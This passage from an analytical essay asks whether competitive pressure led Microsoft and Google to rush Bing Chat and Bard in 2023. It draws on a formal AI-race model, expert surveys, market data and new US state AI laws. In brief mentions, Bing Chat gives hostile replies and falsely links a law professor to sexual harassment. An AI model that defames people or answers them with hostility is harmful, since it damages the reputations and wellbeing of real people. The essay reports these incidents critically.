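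In August 2026 Google announced another move, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). In early September, a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would transfer from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini developers were building, and Google turned down some who asked to join research groups that were staying, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs...* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together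 would help them shape safety across all its models and products. Two years earlier Pichai had moved responsibility staff into DeepMind so that they would be near the people building the models.

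## Does the case show that competition makes AI companies less careful?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, appeared two months after the Times article. It presents Sam Schillace's email from the article alongside three industrial disasters that it blames on competitive pressure.

In the 1960s Ford was losing American buyers to imported cars, and it set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. The petrol tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision. A jury later found Ford liable for deaths and injuries. Boeing, competing with Airbus, rushed out an updated airliner without properly testing its new flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. As profits fell at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the owner cut back on maintenance and training, and in 1984 gas leaked from the plant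 and killed thousands.

These cases show that commercial pressure can lead to lethal shortcuts, but not how often it does. Hendrycks and his colleagues picked disasters, so their list leaves out hurried products that turned out fine. Bhopal also fits poorly, because its owner was saving money at a struggling business rather than rushing a product to market. Elsewhere they discuss Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as failures of organisation, and neither a Soviet power station nor NASA had a commercial rival.

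The main argument is that strict safety procedures slow a company down, so it loses ground to competitors that don't follow them, and even developers who want to be careful end up taking less care.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes a similar argument with a mathematical model. In the model, several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

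A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level more than *d* below it. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or total safety if *d*/*e* is above 1.

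With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4 compared with 0.3 for losing. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.2, the same leader takes every precaution.

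More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Information can also raise the risk. Under the same conditions, two teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Teams that can see a rival close behind them cut their precautions further.

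The model partly fits what happened in 2023. ChatGPT showed Google how capable a competitor had become, and within weeks Jen Gennai was suggesting a lower pass mark for fairness. But the model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whereas Microsoft and Google each bore some of the harm from their own mistakes. Bard's error in February hurt Alphabet's shareholders but not Microsoft. If a company expects a rival's recklessness to hurt mainly the rival, it has less reason to be reckless too.

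Other harms fell on outsiders, such as the law professor whom Bing falsely linked to sexual harassment. A company can neglect harms like that even if it has no competitors.

The model also assumes a single winner, who chooses a safety level once. Chatbot companies can share a market and fix their products after release, as Microsoft did when it limited Bing Chat's conversations. Armstrong and colleagues were writing about a far more powerful technology, with which developers might not get a second attempt. Their result is a reason to worry about later systems, but it can't explain why managers hurried in 2023.

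### Other explanations for the haste

Bing Chat partly supports OpenAI's argument that companies learn from releasing their systems, because its users surprised Microsoft within days, although its hostile replies had already drawn complaints in India. But the argument better supports a small, gradual release than a lower standard for passing review, since a company can learn from ten thousand users without giving their safety less weight.

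A second view is that Google had been too cautious and, by holding back Meena, let OpenAI win the public's attention with a similar product. In *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, Meyer (2023) wrote in October 2023 that Satya Nadella's strategy had "forced Google to scramble". Microsoft had just reported 29 percent growth in its cloud business, compared with 22 percent for Google's, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 6 percent. People who hold this view and people who fear a race can agree that waiting hurt Google in the market, but they disagree about whether it protected anyone.

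Managers may also be right to overrule reviewers. A reviewer's job is to look for harm, and somebody else has to weigh that harm against a product's usefulness. Bard turned out tamer than Bing Chat, so the decision to release it is poor evidence of carelessness by itself. Gennai's suggestion of a lower pass mark is harder to explain this way. It was about products in general, so it can't have come from a judgement that reviewers had got Bard wrong.

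Companies can be hasty without a race. Microsoft released Tay in 2016, when nobody was competing to launch chatbots, and even before ChatGPT came out, its managers were probably under pressure to ship OpenAI's models. But in practice, ambition is hard to separate from rivalry. *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (Axios, May 2025) quotes Jay Parikh, who led the company's core AI engineering, as saying "It's all about speed" and explaining that he meant learning faster than everybody else.

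The most informative comparison, between Google in 2020 and Google in 2023, gives decent evidence that competition mattered. Google kept Meena from the public in 2020, when it had no serious rival in search. By 2023 it had one, and it released Bard, which ran on Meena's successor. Its published AI principles stayed the same throughout.

ChatGPT gave Google a rival, but it also showed that the public would put up with a chatbot that makes mistakes. Even a monopolist might have become less cautious after learning that. The technology had also improved in the meantime, so nobody can say how much of the change at Google came from competition.

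Competition doesn't always make a company less careful. In March 2026 Microsoft was behind its rivals, and a free program called OpenClaw had become popular with developers. OpenClaw lets an AI model act on a user's behalf around the clock, but it needs passwords and payment details to be useful. Nadella told a conference that he couldn't launch it because people would see that as "Microsoft launching a virus" (Kahn, 2026, *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*). He asked his staff to build a more secure version instead. Microsoft sells to large businesses that demand security, so it could have lost customers through a careless launch. By contrast, people who tried free chatbots in 2023 had no easy way to compare how often each one was wrong.

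### Did moving first pay?

A company minds losing a race more if it believes in a first-mover advantage, a lasting lead for whoever releases a new kind of product first. Microsoft opened Bing Chat six weeks before Google opened Bard, so how the two companies did afterward is a rough test of that belief.

Kahn reported that by about spring 2025, Copilot had stalled at roughly 20 million weekly users and the new Bing had "barely dented" Google's share of search. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini, formerly Bard, has since passed 1 billion monthly users, after gaining 350 million in a year. Weekly and monthly figures aren't directly comparable, and the Copilot figure is old. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed no new total for the quarter that ended in September 2026, but said daily users had risen more than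 fivefold in a year. Even if weekly use grew as fast as daily use, Copilot would have only about a tenth as many weekly users as Gemini has monthly users.

Microsoft has done better with office workers, though slowly. In May 2026, about 20 million people paid for Copilot in its office software, fewer than 4.5 percent of that software's customers. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reported growth of another 20 million in the following quarter, which would have roughly doubled the total.

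ChatGPT is better evidence for a first-mover advantage. It had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. Earlier in the year, OpenAI said ChatGPT had six times as many monthly visits as the next largest AI app. Even with that lead, OpenAI passed 1 billion active users later than it had expected, in July, because of stronger competition, CTV News reported.

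Microsoft's results are weak evidence about whether moving first helps, because the company had problems unrelated to timing. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from training models above a certain size, and OpenAI was selling to the same businesses. The partnership has also been very profitable. By March 2026 Microsoft's AI business was on course for $37 billion in annual sales, and it owned 27 percent of OpenAI. Much of that success comes from its decision to invest in OpenAI in 2019. It's hard to see what the company gained by launching Bing Chat in February 2023 rather than, say, May.

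Microsoft has spent much of 2026 trying to catch up. Semafor's reporter concluded in June that the company had moved first but the best products had come from elsewhere. The reporter also concluded that this is "not a winner-take-all market". If so, companies had less to lose by waiting than believers in first-mover advantage would expect. Managers couldn't have known this in early 2023, and in October 2023 Meyer thought Microsoft's gamble seemed to be succeeding.

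### What experts on AI risk expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts on how dangerous this kind of competition is, among other AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The study recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics", the study's term for an AI race between companies or states.

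For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with cyberattacks and weapons for the highest average severity among 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments continued as they were. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the experts' estimate fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study.

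One participant expected companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies had done before. Another thought the industry could reduce the problem fairly easily by setting up a jointly owned insurance company, which developers could use to police each other and set minimum standards.

The percentages deserve some scepticism. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The people who worry most may also be the most likely to volunteer. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, so few are likely to have seen how such a company decides to launch a product.

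The survey also can't show whether competition makes developers careless, because its definition of competitive dynamics already included an increased risk of unsafe releases, and the experts were estimating how much harm would follow. Their answers suggest that people who study AI risk take races seriously, but they are weaker evidence that a race explains what Microsoft and Google did.

### Would current rules have covered Bard?

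No American law on advanced AI models restricted Google's release of Bard in March 2023. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

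Google is easily large enough for these laws to apply to it, but California's SB 53 would probably not have covered Bard. The law is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, whereas bad advice about scuba diving harms one diver at a time. For the same reason, the law's protection for whistleblowers might not have helped a reviewer who wanted to warn the public about such advice. The law also applies only to models trained with far more computing power than Google used for the one behind Bard.

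Microsoft built Bing Chat on a model that OpenAI had trained, so a law aimed at developers would have put most of the duties on OpenAI, even though Microsoft decided when to launch it.

Outside auditors might better address the problem at Google. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Google but not Microsoft, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so it isn't yet clear whether auditors will examine ordinary product launches.

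If they do, they should ask for the reviewers' original drafts as well as the versions that reached senior leaders. An audit after the launch would not have delayed Bard, but a manager who expected one would have had a good reason to leave the reviewers' advice in.
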